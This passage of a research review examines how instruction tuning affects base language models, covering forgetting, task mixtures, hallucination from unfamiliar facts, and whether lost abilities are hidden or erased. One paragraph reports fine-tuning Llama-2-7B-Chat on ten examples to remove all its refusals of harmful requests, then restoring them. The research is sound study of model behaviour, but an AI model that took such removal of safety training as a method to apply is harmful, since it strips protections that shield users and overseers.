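The best prompt for a comparison depends on its purpose. Researchers testing whether training has damaged a model's knowledge should give each version a prompt that suits it. But most people type a plain request and care about the answer they get. Base models handle plain requests badly, so a comparison without worked examples would probably make the gains from instruction tuning look larger. A wrong format can also be a real fault, for instance when another program has to read the answer.

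### Why CapTrack found larger losses

In their controlled comparison, Thede and colleagues found an average fall of 12.66% after instruction tuning. This seems to contradict these results, but they studied a different situation and did not measure the same thing.

Harmon and colleagues began with base models, which have a lot to gain from learning to answer requests, while Thede and colleagues began with models that had already made those gains and could lose some of what they had learned. But a second round of training does not always do much damage. Harmon and colleagues also tested s1.1, a series of Qwen models that had already been tuned and were then trained further on a small set of reasoning examples. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 7.7% of the questions and gained 9.1%, and the 32-billion-parameter version lost 3.9% and gained 6.2%.

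The training also differed. Alibaba and Meta could adjust their data and settings for each model and keep the version that worked best, while Thede and colleagues used one fixed configuration for all seven models. Alibaba and Meta also followed supervised fine-tuning with preference training, so the results for their "instruction-tuned" models reflect both stages. Thede and colleagues found that preference optimization after instruction tuning recovered some of the losses, and the same may have happened in the released models.

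Careful developers can also make a model look better than it is. They tend to check well-known benchmarks, including many that Harmon and colleagues used, and may fix a loss on those tests while missing one elsewhere.

The choice of tests probably accounts for much of the gap. Thede and colleagues measured many of their largest falls in the length and formatting of answers, the willingness to attempt unclear requests, and performance in several languages. Harmon and colleagues tested mainly knowledge and reasoning, almost entirely in English. They left safety and truthfulness out of comparisons with base models because worked examples in the prompt would have influenced the behavior they wanted to measure. Chen and Jumelet found losses in multilingual grammar, which shows that released models can lose abilities that an English test of knowledge would miss.

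The two groups count losses differently, but this does not explain the gap. Thede and colleagues compared average scores, in which gains cancel losses, while Harmon and colleagues counted losses separately. Before the correction for guessing, counting losses separately can never show less forgetting than comparing averages on the same answers. Instruction tuning raised the average score of all four general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, so comparing their averages would have shown no forgetting. However, Thede and colleagues report relative changes, which make their losses look somewhat larger.

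Both sets of results can therefore be correct. A company may release a carefully trained general-purpose assistant that has lost little of what common benchmarks measure. Another company that trains this assistant further on its own documents with standard settings should expect results closer to those of Thede and colleagues.

### Whether larger models avoid the losses

An early and more optimistic claim was that the alignment tax would largely disappear as models grew. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by researchers at Anthropic, reported in 2021 that modest interventions "do not compromise the performance of large models". The evidence came from testing a prompt made up of about 4,600 words of invented conversations with a helpful assistant on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers presume that the small models did worse because the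 prompt confused them. Because these tests involved no further training, they could not show whether large models would also keep their abilities after instruction tuning.

Later evidence supports a weaker claim, that larger models forget less overall but can lose more in some areas. In the Qwen2.5 series, forgetting fell from 8.5% to 6.7% as models grew more than tenfold, and in the Coder series it fell from 13.0% to 8.4%. But the largest Qwen2.5 model lost 15.3% of the knowledge questions, compared with 6.8% for the smallest, and it also lost more of the culture questions.

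Harmon and colleagues contradict themselves on whether larger models gain more from instruction tuning, writing in one place that backward transfer rises with size and in another that it falls. In their tables, overall gains in the Qwen2.5 series fall from 11.0% at 7 billion parameters to 8.2% at 32 billion, while the Coder series has no steady trend. But larger models know more before tuning, so they have less left to gain. As a share of the answers that the base model did not know, gains rise from about 21% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to about 30% for the largest, and from 14% to 27% in the Coder series.

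Other studies disagree about how model size affects forgetting. Harmon and colleagues cite work in which larger pretrained models forgot less, but those models had no more than about 100 million parameters. They also cite an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect between 4 billion and 80 billion parameters, although their small and medium-sized models lost the most in math.

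In Chen and Jumelet's grammar tests, models of similar size had very different losses. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, lost the most, and Qwen 3.5, with 35 billion, lost the least. TinyAya, the smallest of the six models at 3.35 billion parameters, lost 2.1 percentage points, less than half as much as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. These models come from different developers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a large model can still lose a good deal.

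## Whether broader instruction coverage increases or reduces the losses

A company that wants a general assistant has to train it on many kinds of tasks, and there are good arguments both that this increases the losses and that it reduces them.

Broader instruction coverage might increase the losses because all the tasks share the same weights. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that shared weights can lead to conflicting gradients, so that a training update that improves one task worsens another. A small model might also lack the capacity for so many tasks. And if the data covers more subjects, more of the example answers may contain facts that the base model hasn't learned.

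Broader instruction data might reduce the losses because it gives the model practice in more of its earlier abilities, which researchers call rehearsal or replay. A model trained on many formats should also be less likely to default to one.

The arithmetic of a training step allows either outcome. If the data contains n tasks in equal shares, with gradients g₁ to gₙ, a small step changes the loss on an earlier ability with gradient h by approximately

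−η × (g₁ · h + … + gₙ · h) / n

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1 and the data has two tasks, whose products with h are −0.3 and −0.1. Their average is −0.2, so one step raises the loss on the earlier ability by 0.02. Adding a third task with a product of 0.5 would make the step lower the loss slightly, while adding one with a product of −0.8 would double the increase. The number of tasks has no effect of its own in this formula. A new task helps the earlier ability if its product is above the average of the others and hurts it if below.

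### Competition for a model's capacity

The best-known evidence that tuning on too many tasks can hurt a model is FLAN's result with small models. Wei and colleagues tuned five sizes of their base model on about 40 tasks. Scores on held-out tasks fell for the models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters but rose for those with 68 billion and 137 billion. The researchers suggested as "one potential explanation" that learning the tasks filled the small models' capacity, but they did not test this. All five models were tuned on the same tasks, so the comparison can't show that 40 tasks harmed a small model more than 10 would have.

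Most later results showed that instruction tuning helps smaller models too. *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU* (2022) contrasts FLAN's result with work by Gupta and colleagues, who found consistent gains in models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models from 77 million to 540 billion parameters can all benefit. The benefit remains doubtful for very small models. *CLASS-IT* (2025) studied models pretrained on a deliberately small amount of text. Instruction tuning helped them somewhat when it was followed by further training on a specific task, but brought no clear benefit on zero-shot tests of grammar and facts.

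*The Flan Collection* (2023) tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,873 tasks. Held-out scores rose roughly log-linearly with the number of tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before reaching the full 1,873. Every training set included the same fixed group of tasks, which let the researchers check whether adding others hurt performance on tasks the model had trained on. Scores on this group peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, although larger models peaked later and fell less. Competition between tasks for limited model capacity would produce this pattern. However, the fixed group may also have made up a smaller share of the training as other tasks were added, which could lower its scores even without a shortage of capacity.

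Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested capacity directly, using facts instead of tasks. They taught Qwen 2.5 models invented facts about which country a place is in, then asked about real places the models had known. Some invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, while a million about places with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If new facts pushed out old ones for lack of room, both kinds should have done similar damage.

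The damage was also greater for names that the untuned model represented more like real cities. The researchers made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. They then measured how close the untuned model's internal representation of each kind was to its representations of real cities (1 means the same direction).

| Kind of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Points lost after 10,000 facts |
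|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two representations. Learning the location of a random identifier causes an equally strong update, but the identifier overlaps so little with Milan that the model keeps its old answer. The experiment covers only one kind of fact, and learning to summarize may not work like learning locations. But it is good evidence that a model can lose knowledge long before it runs out of capacity, and that even very narrow data can cause the loss.

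### Tasks that help and tasks that interfere

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) also looked for competition between the tasks in a mixture. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, they fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics, code and general conversations. They trained some models on one dataset and others on all three, using from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it.

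The mixture usually gave better results than a single dataset when there was very little data, but it gave worse results with all the data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results reversed between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data. The mixture contained everything in the single dataset plus the other two datasets, so a shortage of relevant examples can't explain the decline.

Dong and colleagues then kept the math and code data fixed and varied the amount of general conversation. Math scores hardly changed, but code scores rose and fell noticeably. They think this happened because the conversations included some code in a different form from the code dataset. If so, tasks interfere most when they are similar but call for different answers.

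Other mixtures also have uneven effects. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025), training on mathematics together with instruction following and summarization made models worse at mathematics but not at the other two tasks. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, found that programming and mathematics helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that some training tasks helped with the same tests regardless of the base model, while the effects of others varied considerably between base models.

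Siboni and Rostami's *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) most carefully separates the effect of how many tasks a model is trained on from the effect of which tasks they are. They had a language model turn 110 neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, multi-hop questions and critiques of a study's methods. They used exercises from the 88 oldest papers for training and those from the 22 newest for testing. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B on always 6,000 examples, divided equally among one to six types, and tested the models on a type left out of training.

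The choice of instruction types in the training data explained about 77% of the variation in accuracy on a left-out type for Qwen and 75% for Mistral, while the number of types explained 11% and 0.3%. For both models, critiques were the worst preparation for multi-hop questions, lowering accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points compared with an average type. When Qwen trained on all seven other types, its accuracy on multi-hop questions rose only from 20% to 22%. It reached 34% when the researchers left out critiques and other types that their earlier runs had shown to be harmful. The effects were also asymmetric, since training on definitions helped with multi-hop questions but training on multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions.

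Siboni and Rostami also show why a rising curve is weak evidence for breadth. Let z_S be 1 if task type S is in the training data and 0 if it is not, so that the number of types is d = Σ z_S. Suppose accuracy on a held-out task is

μ + Σ β_S z_S + γd

where β_S is the effect of type S and γ is a bonus for each additional type, whatever it is. Adding any number c to every β_S and subtracting c from γ gives exactly the same predictions. No amount of data can therefore separate a benefit of breadth from the average benefit of the types involved. FLAN's rising scores show that adding a typical cluster helped, which does not mean that every cluster did.

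On the other types of exercise, the mixtures chosen to suit one target scored on average 2.4 points lower than the mixture of all seven, though 2.7 points higher than training on the single best type. This is some support for rehearsal, since the broader mixtures gave practice in more of what the researchers tested. The study is limited, however, because a program judged open answers by their similarity to reference answers. Almost all the tests were also on exercises from the same subject, so we can learn little from them about the models' other abilities.

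### Whether broad data rehearses earlier abilities

Thede and colleagues compared broad and specialized data more directly. They took a set of general examples from the Tülu 3 collection, equal in size to their legal dataset, and trained the same medium-sized models (8 to 14 billion parameters) on each dataset with the same settings. If broad data protected a model's abilities in general, the models trained on Tülu 3 should have lost less in every area.

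The general data caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning, but slightly less on reworded questions. Models trained on it lost more of their tendency to refuse unsafe requests and followed instructions a little less well. However, they kept to required output formats better and covered more of the main points in their answers. These results are averages over instruction tuning, preference optimization and the two combined.

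Half of the legal instruction-tuning dataset was already general, so the contrast between the datasets was smaller than it sounds. Thede and colleagues therefore also trained on the legal examples alone, keeping the total amount of training the same. The results were again mixed. In several cases, including general data made the losses worse, particularly in default behavior and in how reliably the models carried out instructions.

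These experiments are evidence against the idea that any broad dataset protects every ability. They are weaker evidence against rehearsing particular abilities, because a general dataset may not include the abilities a test measures. For example, *AutoIndexer* (2026) describes a model tuned on eight collections of general and coding instructions, with mathematics added. Despite this breadth, its scores fell on tests whose prompts contain several solved problems followed by a new one. Each training example was a single instruction with no solved problems before it, so the model had no practice with this format. The developers devoted about 17% of the final mixture to fixing this weakness.

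Developers of specialized models also rely on rehearsal. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning data made up mostly of tasks in which a model works on software by itself. The developers included other kinds of task, about 22% of the tokens, to limit forgetting. Without a version trained on the other 78% alone, we can't tell how much this helped.

### Answers that contain unfamiliar facts

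Broad data might also do harm through the facts in its answers. One dataset includes a question about where Benedict is located, with the answer Hubbard County. The base model didn't know this and suggested Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. Training on this example can lower the loss by making the model memorize the answer. But the example looks the same whether or not the model knows the fact, so training can also lower the loss by making the model more willing to name a plausible place whenever someone asks such a question. Researchers call the resulting false statements hallucinations.

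In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They asked it each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data while keeping the number of training examples fixed.

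The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had not yet learned most of them. They had done a great deal of harm after 50 passes. The next table shows accuracy on new questions, both overall and on facts the base model had known reliably.

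| Facts in the training data | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Reliably known, early stop | Reliably known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Known less reliably | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The relationship was close to a straight line. If k is the share of the training examples that are known facts the model has fitted, and u is the same for unknown facts, accuracy in percent is approximately

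36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

If half of the examples are unknown facts, a model that has fitted all the known ones and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. If it then fits the unknown ones too, its predicted score falls to 36.4%.

Kaplan and colleagues found much the same with newer models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model had known reliably reached 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. With known facts only, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The loss was much smaller with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% before tuning to 79.5% at the end, although it had been higher during training.

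Learning to guess does not explain all of this. The facts about random identifiers were as unfamiliar as those about realistic names, and the model learned both completely, yet only the facts about realistic names seriously damaged its recall of earlier facts. Interference between similar facts explains those losses better. But Kaplan and colleagues tested the model only on facts it had learned earlier, so their test could not show whether it had become more likely to invent answers about things it had never learned.

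Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied that problem in ordinary instruction data. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base and 3,468 conversations from a dataset called OASST1, and rewrote the example answers to fit what the base model knew:

1. A second language model split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each claim that required knowledge.
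2. The base model answered each question twice.
3. A claim counted as known if at least two of the five questions drew an answer that supported it, and no more than two drew an answer that contradicted it.
4. The second model removed the unknown claims and rewrote the answer, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed this test. The researchers tuned one model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then checked what each wrote about 500 varied subjects and 500 people. With the rewritten answers, the share of claims that outside sources supported rose from 76.6% to 84.2% on the varied subjects and from 36.0% to 56.2% in the biographies.

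Much of this improvement came from answering less often. The model tuned on rewritten answers declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 for the other model, and its biographies contained about half as many supported claims in total. It also refused more questions that it could have answered. The two models' average scores on four general benchmarks were nearly the same, at 68.9 and 69.8.

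The rewriting changed several things at once, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They kept the prompts, settings, 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals fixed, and changed only which claims requiring knowledge stayed in the answers.

| Known share of claims requiring knowledge | Refusals, varied subjects | Supported claims, varied subjects | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims, biographies |
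|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 84.7% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 78.7% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 79.0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but the model trained only on known claims refused far more often. This is good evidence that training on unfamiliar claims teaches a model to answer when it lacks the knowledge. Surprisingly, a model trained on half unknown claims did about as badly as one trained only on unknown claims, which does not fit the linear relationship Gekhman and colleagues found. The answers with fewer known claims were also shorter on average (12.6 claims at 0% known, compared with 16.5 at 100%), and the test used one model and one dataset.

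These results don't show that breadth itself is the cause. Translation, summarization and rewriting take most of their facts from the prompt, so a broad collection of such tasks can teach few new facts, while a narrow collection of biographies may teach thousands. Becker and colleagues also tuned the same base model on the much larger Tülu 3 collection. Of the resulting model's claims, 79.1% were supported on the varied subjects and 34.4% in biographies, both close to the results from the original OASST1 answers.

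### An experiment that would isolate breadth

On this evidence, the number of task types poorly predicts how much a model will lose. Which tasks are chosen, how similar they are to what the model already does, and how many unfamiliar facts the answers contain all matter more. But the evidence on prior capabilities is limited, because most studies change something else along with breadth. Wei and colleagues added datasets whenever they added task clusters, and the Tülu 3 data differs from the legal data in style as well as variety.

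The amount of training data alone can have a large effect on forgetting. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on some language pairs and tested on others forgot more when they were trained on more data from the same source. A broad collection that is also large could therefore cause more forgetting even if its breadth did no harm.

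Siboni and Rostami came closest to running the experiment needed, because they kept the number of examples and the training settings fixed. But their models had already been instruction-tuned, the number of tokens varied, and they hardly tested what the models could do before.

A better experiment would start with base models of several sizes whose pretraining included no instruction data. Researchers would build training sets with 1, 4, 16 and 64 task types from a pool of perhaps 64. For the sets with 1, 4 and 16 types, they would draw several random selections, because a single selection might include a very helpful or harmful type. Every set would have the same number of examples and answer tokens and the same share of unfamiliar facts. One model would write all the answers, and the learning rate and number of training steps would stay fixed.

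If the total number of examples is fixed, each instruction type gets fewer of them as the number of types grows. A second series would therefore keep the number of examples per type constant and let the total rise. A third would keep the types the same and vary the amount of data, to show how much of the difference came from having more data.

The researchers would test each model on held-out tasks and on abilities it had before instruction tuning, such as translation, grammar, factual recall and learning from worked examples. Some of these abilities should have related tasks in the training pool and others should have none. Each version of a model would need a prompt that suits it, and the researchers would count lost and gained answers separately.

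If competition is the main effect, losses should grow with the number of types, especially in small models. If rehearsal matters more, losses should shrink, but mainly for abilities that the added tasks exercise. If losses vary more among random task sets of the same size than between small and large sets, developers would do better to choose tasks carefully than to add as many as they can.

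## Whether the lost abilities are erased or only harder to bring out

When a tuned model fails a question that its base model could answer, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but respond to the prompt differently. If the knowledge is still there, a better prompt can bring it out with little effort. Otherwise, developers have to train the model again, which takes suitable data and may damage other abilities.

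Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, separate the two possibilities with a formula much like the earlier one for answer formats. Let t stand for a task that the model might take a prompt x to call for. The probability of an answer y is then

p(y | x) = Σ p(t | x) × p(y | x, t)

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. The first factor is the model's guess about the task, and the second is how it carries the task out. Suppose a model recognizes requests for translation 90% of the time and translates correctly in 90% of those cases, so it succeeds 81% of the time. If tuning lowers the first figure to 30%, success falls to 27%. If tuning lowers the second figure to 30% instead, success also falls to 27%. The score is the same, but only in the second case has the model become worse at translating.

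### Four tests and their limits

Researchers use four main tests to tell a hidden ability from an erased one:

- They give both versions of the model the same prompt, so that a difference in prompts can't explain the gap.
- They draw many answers to each question instead of one, and check whether any is right.
- They put worked examples in the prompt, which make the task and the form of the answer clear.
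- They retrain the tuned model briefly, on material that does not contain the answers they will test.

If a test brings the right answers back, the ability survived instruction tuning. Otherwise, the ability may be gone, or the test may have been too weak to bring it out.

Even an identical prompt may suit one model better than the other. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught invented facts to Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". It then completed such sentences correctly 99.5% of the time. It got none right when the request was a list item, "- Capital of X:", but 94.8% right when the list item ended in "is". Another copy was trained on other facts in five different wordings before identical training on these facts. It answered the original list form correctly 97.7% of the time.

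Jang and colleagues also restored the first copy's answers without changing the prompt. They replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the successful wording produced, and accuracy on the list form rose from zero to 96.3%. The models were small and the facts mostly fictional, but the result shows that a model can retain facts and still completely fail to produce them in response to a particular prompt.

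The number of samples matters because a hidden answer may be rare. If each sample has probability q of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each sample has a 5% chance of being right, ten samples will include a right answer only 40% of the time, while 100 samples will include one 99.4% of the time. But taking many samples can also make a model seem to have an ability it lacks. A model that picks at random among four options will be right at least once in 20 tries 99.7% of the time.

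Worked examples can fail because tuning may damage the model's ability to learn from them. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a series of classification tasks and tested it on HellaSwag. Its score without examples fell from 57.9 to 47.4, and its score with five examples fell further, from 59.0 to 24.2.

### The implicit inference account

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2023 that fine-tuning suppresses abilities a model still has, as summarized in *Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In their explanation, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to infer that a prompt calls for one of the tasks in the tuning data. The first factor in the formula above changes more than the second. Researchers call this implicit inference because the model's output doesn't include the inferred task. If the explanation is right, old behavior should return when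 a prompt looks unlike the tuning data, or when worked examples make the intended task obvious.

Chen and colleagues provide evidence for the second prediction. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on four-option medical exam questions, with answers that gave the correct option and an explanation. They then tested the model on trivia facts. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% when it had to write the answer itself, but barely changed on the same facts when it could choose from a list.

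The researchers examined 300 questions that the base model had answered correctly and the tuned model had not. They classed 77.3% of these failures as problems of format or length. The test required an exact match with a reference answer, so a correct answer inside a long explanation counted as wrong. When the prompt included four worked examples, the tuned model answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly.

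Most of this loss was therefore recoverable, and much of it came only from how the model phrased its answers. The multiple-choice result is less persuasive than the recovery, because the tuning data had given the model practice at choosing from four options. Even with the worked examples, the model left about 30 of the 300 questions unanswered, and Chen and colleagues accept that some of the failures were plainly wrong answers. Their training data was also much narrower than a general instruction dataset.

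The same training can both hide an old ability and partly overwrite it, because when a model mistakes a new task for an old one, some of the correction changes the old ability. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model containing two experts, A for an existing ability and B for a new task. The output is a weighted average of the two, with weight ε on A. When the new task's examples produce an error, training under squared loss divides the correction between A and B in the ratio ε to 1 − ε. If the model takes the new examples for the old task 10% of the time, A receives a tenth of the correction. At 40%, A receives four-tenths, and more of the old ability changes.

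### Recovery after brief retraining

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a recovery test in which they controlled everything the model knew. They trained a new model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about those people. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 more. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

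To find out whether the facts had survived, the researchers took copies of the model at various points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The practice questions did not contain the test answers, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and those from the end of training recovered to 96%, so the model had kept almost all of the facts even though its score had dropped by about 90 points.

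Zheng and colleagues report a similar reversal for safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused all the harmful requests in a test. After training for ten passes on ten examples designed to make it fully obedient, it refused none. Training it on ten refusals then raised the refusal rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original behavior had survived, because ten examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch. The biography experiment avoids this problem because nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's.

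Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of ordinary instruction tuning in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*. They tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base models for up to ten passes on the Alpaca dataset. After each stage, they tried to restore the model by training it on ordinary web text with about as many tokens as one pass through the instructions. They chose passages that Llama already predicted well, so that the text would bring back the old style without teaching the model much new. Then they tested its knowledge with the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC.

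Early in tuning, most scores fell below the base model's, but restoration brought them back to that level or higher. Zhang and colleagues call this pseudo forgetting. Later in tuning, the restored models stayed clearly below the base model, which the researchers call actual forgetting. Actual forgetting began after about four passes for the 7-billion-parameter model and about two for the larger one.

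This is good evidence that the answer can change during a single training run. It may also explain why results differ between studies, since developers differ widely in how long they train (16 passes for InstructGPT, about one for Muse Glimmer 30B). But the thresholds of two and four passes come from one dataset and one family of models. Also, if a single short round of retraining fails to restore a score, the knowledge may still be there, because a longer round or more suitable text might have worked.

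### What changes inside the model

Jiang and colleagues looked in the model's internal activity for signs of which task it had inferred. They used function vectors, which other researchers had introduced as compact internal representations of tasks. To calculate one, they gave the model worked examples of a task and found the ten attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) with the largest effect on correct answers. They then averaged each head's output over many prompts and added the ten averages.

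They trained four chat models on series of tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and measured each model's function vectors during training. When a model's score on an older task fell, the vector for that task had usually moved away from its original direction, and when the score recovered, the vector had usually moved back. In one case, a series of text-writing tasks followed by tests on HellaSwag, the fit between score and vector similarity had an R² of 0.873, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

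The researchers also tested whether changing the vectors would change the scores. Adding the original vector back while the tuned model was answering raised one set of HellaSwag scores by 7.3 points on average. In another test, subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that the old functions are "not overwritten" but overshadowed by new ones.

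The measurements support the more limited conclusion that at least part of the lost ability survived, since some of the performance came back without any change to the weights. The researchers tried the original vector in five layers and reported the best result, which makes the recovery look somewhat larger. All four models had already been through instruction tuning and preference training, so the experiments test the effects of later training on a series of tasks.

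Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a way to separate hidden from eroded facts inside a model. Each possible answer has a score, and fine-tuning changes the scores for every old fact. They divide the change for fact a into two parts:

change in scores for fact a = c + vₐ

Here c is the average change over all old facts of the same type, such as hometowns, and vₐ is the remaining change, which is specific to each fact. Researchers trained a small model on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on data that contained new facts but no old ones. Its recall of the old facts collapsed early in fine-tuning, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the researchers subtracted c, only the slow decline remained.

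They attribute this to the similarity of the prompts. The model represents all questions about hometowns in similar ways, so learning new answers shifts every old fact in the same direction, towards those answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another and become readable again once the model removes the shared shift. Changes specific to individual facts build up more slowly, and nothing reverses them.

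The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, on new facts. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. When they were about real products, recall kept declining. The researchers suggest that the kind of product hints at its maker, so the shared push stays useful and the model never removes it. For both kinds of facts, removing the largest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

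This is the strongest evidence here that one training run can both make facts harder to retrieve and gradually erase them. But it comes from fine-tuning one small pretrained model on new facts, and general instruction data may not shift old facts in a shared direction as clearly.

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined where in a model the changes occur. They compared base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the similarity between the two versions' internal representations (1 means the same structure) stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. In a separate fine-tuning run on a 13-billion-parameter model, the size of the weight changes rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the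 last.

Zhao and colleagues describe new information as overwriting old information in the top layers, but they did not measure overwriting. A changed representation may still contain the old information in another form. When they swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter model, MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points in the example they give. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that the existing knowledge may be fully retained.

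### Comparing base and tuned models with many samples

Two comparisons from 2026 apply several of these tests to released models. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested 16 models with 0.6 billion to one trillion parameters. They measured pass@20, the share of problems for which at least one of 20 answers is right. The table shows some of their results on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

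| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Without examples in the prompt, the larger tuned models trailed their base models by 27 to 33 points. Eight worked examples shrank those gaps to less than 4 points, and Qwen3 14B's tuned version moved slightly ahead. A prompt can't restore an ability erased from the weights, so the tuned models had kept most of their ability to solve these problems.

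The gaps without examples are much less informative, because the base and tuned models did not get equal chances. For the base models, the researchers started each of the 20 answers with a different likely first token, and a small language model then extracted the final answer from the text. The tuned models had to write their answers in JSON, a strict data format, and the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.05.

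Temperature controls how much a program favors likely tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T before choosing, so at 0.05 it uses the 20th power. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the less likely one then appears about 0.03% of the time. The 20 answers from a tuned model were probably often nearly identical, while those from a base model began in 20 different ways. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left using identical sampling methods to future work.

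The size of the gap also depended on the grading program. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, the base version of Qwen3 14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points with one grader and by 0.8 with another. One grader rejected a correct fraction because the answer used a different typesetting command from the reference. Both rejected the answer "C" when the reference was "(C)".

Worked examples did not close every gap. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, the base version of Llama 3 70B led the instruction-tuned version by 6.8 points with no examples and by 19.1 with one. This could point to a more lasting loss, but the base models' answers were again more varied. The published figures may also contain errors, since two base models from different developers have identical scores in six of the seven MedCalc categories.

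### The "instruction tax" on facts

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) make a stronger case for lost knowledge. They asked models for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes, and accepted answers within 5% of the true figure. They tried several wordings, sampled 8 to 12 answers per question and used the most common one. They tested the tuned models both in a chat and with the same unfinished sentences they had given the base models.

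| Model | Base, sentence completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, sentence completion | Right answer in any sample, base | Right answer in any sample, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
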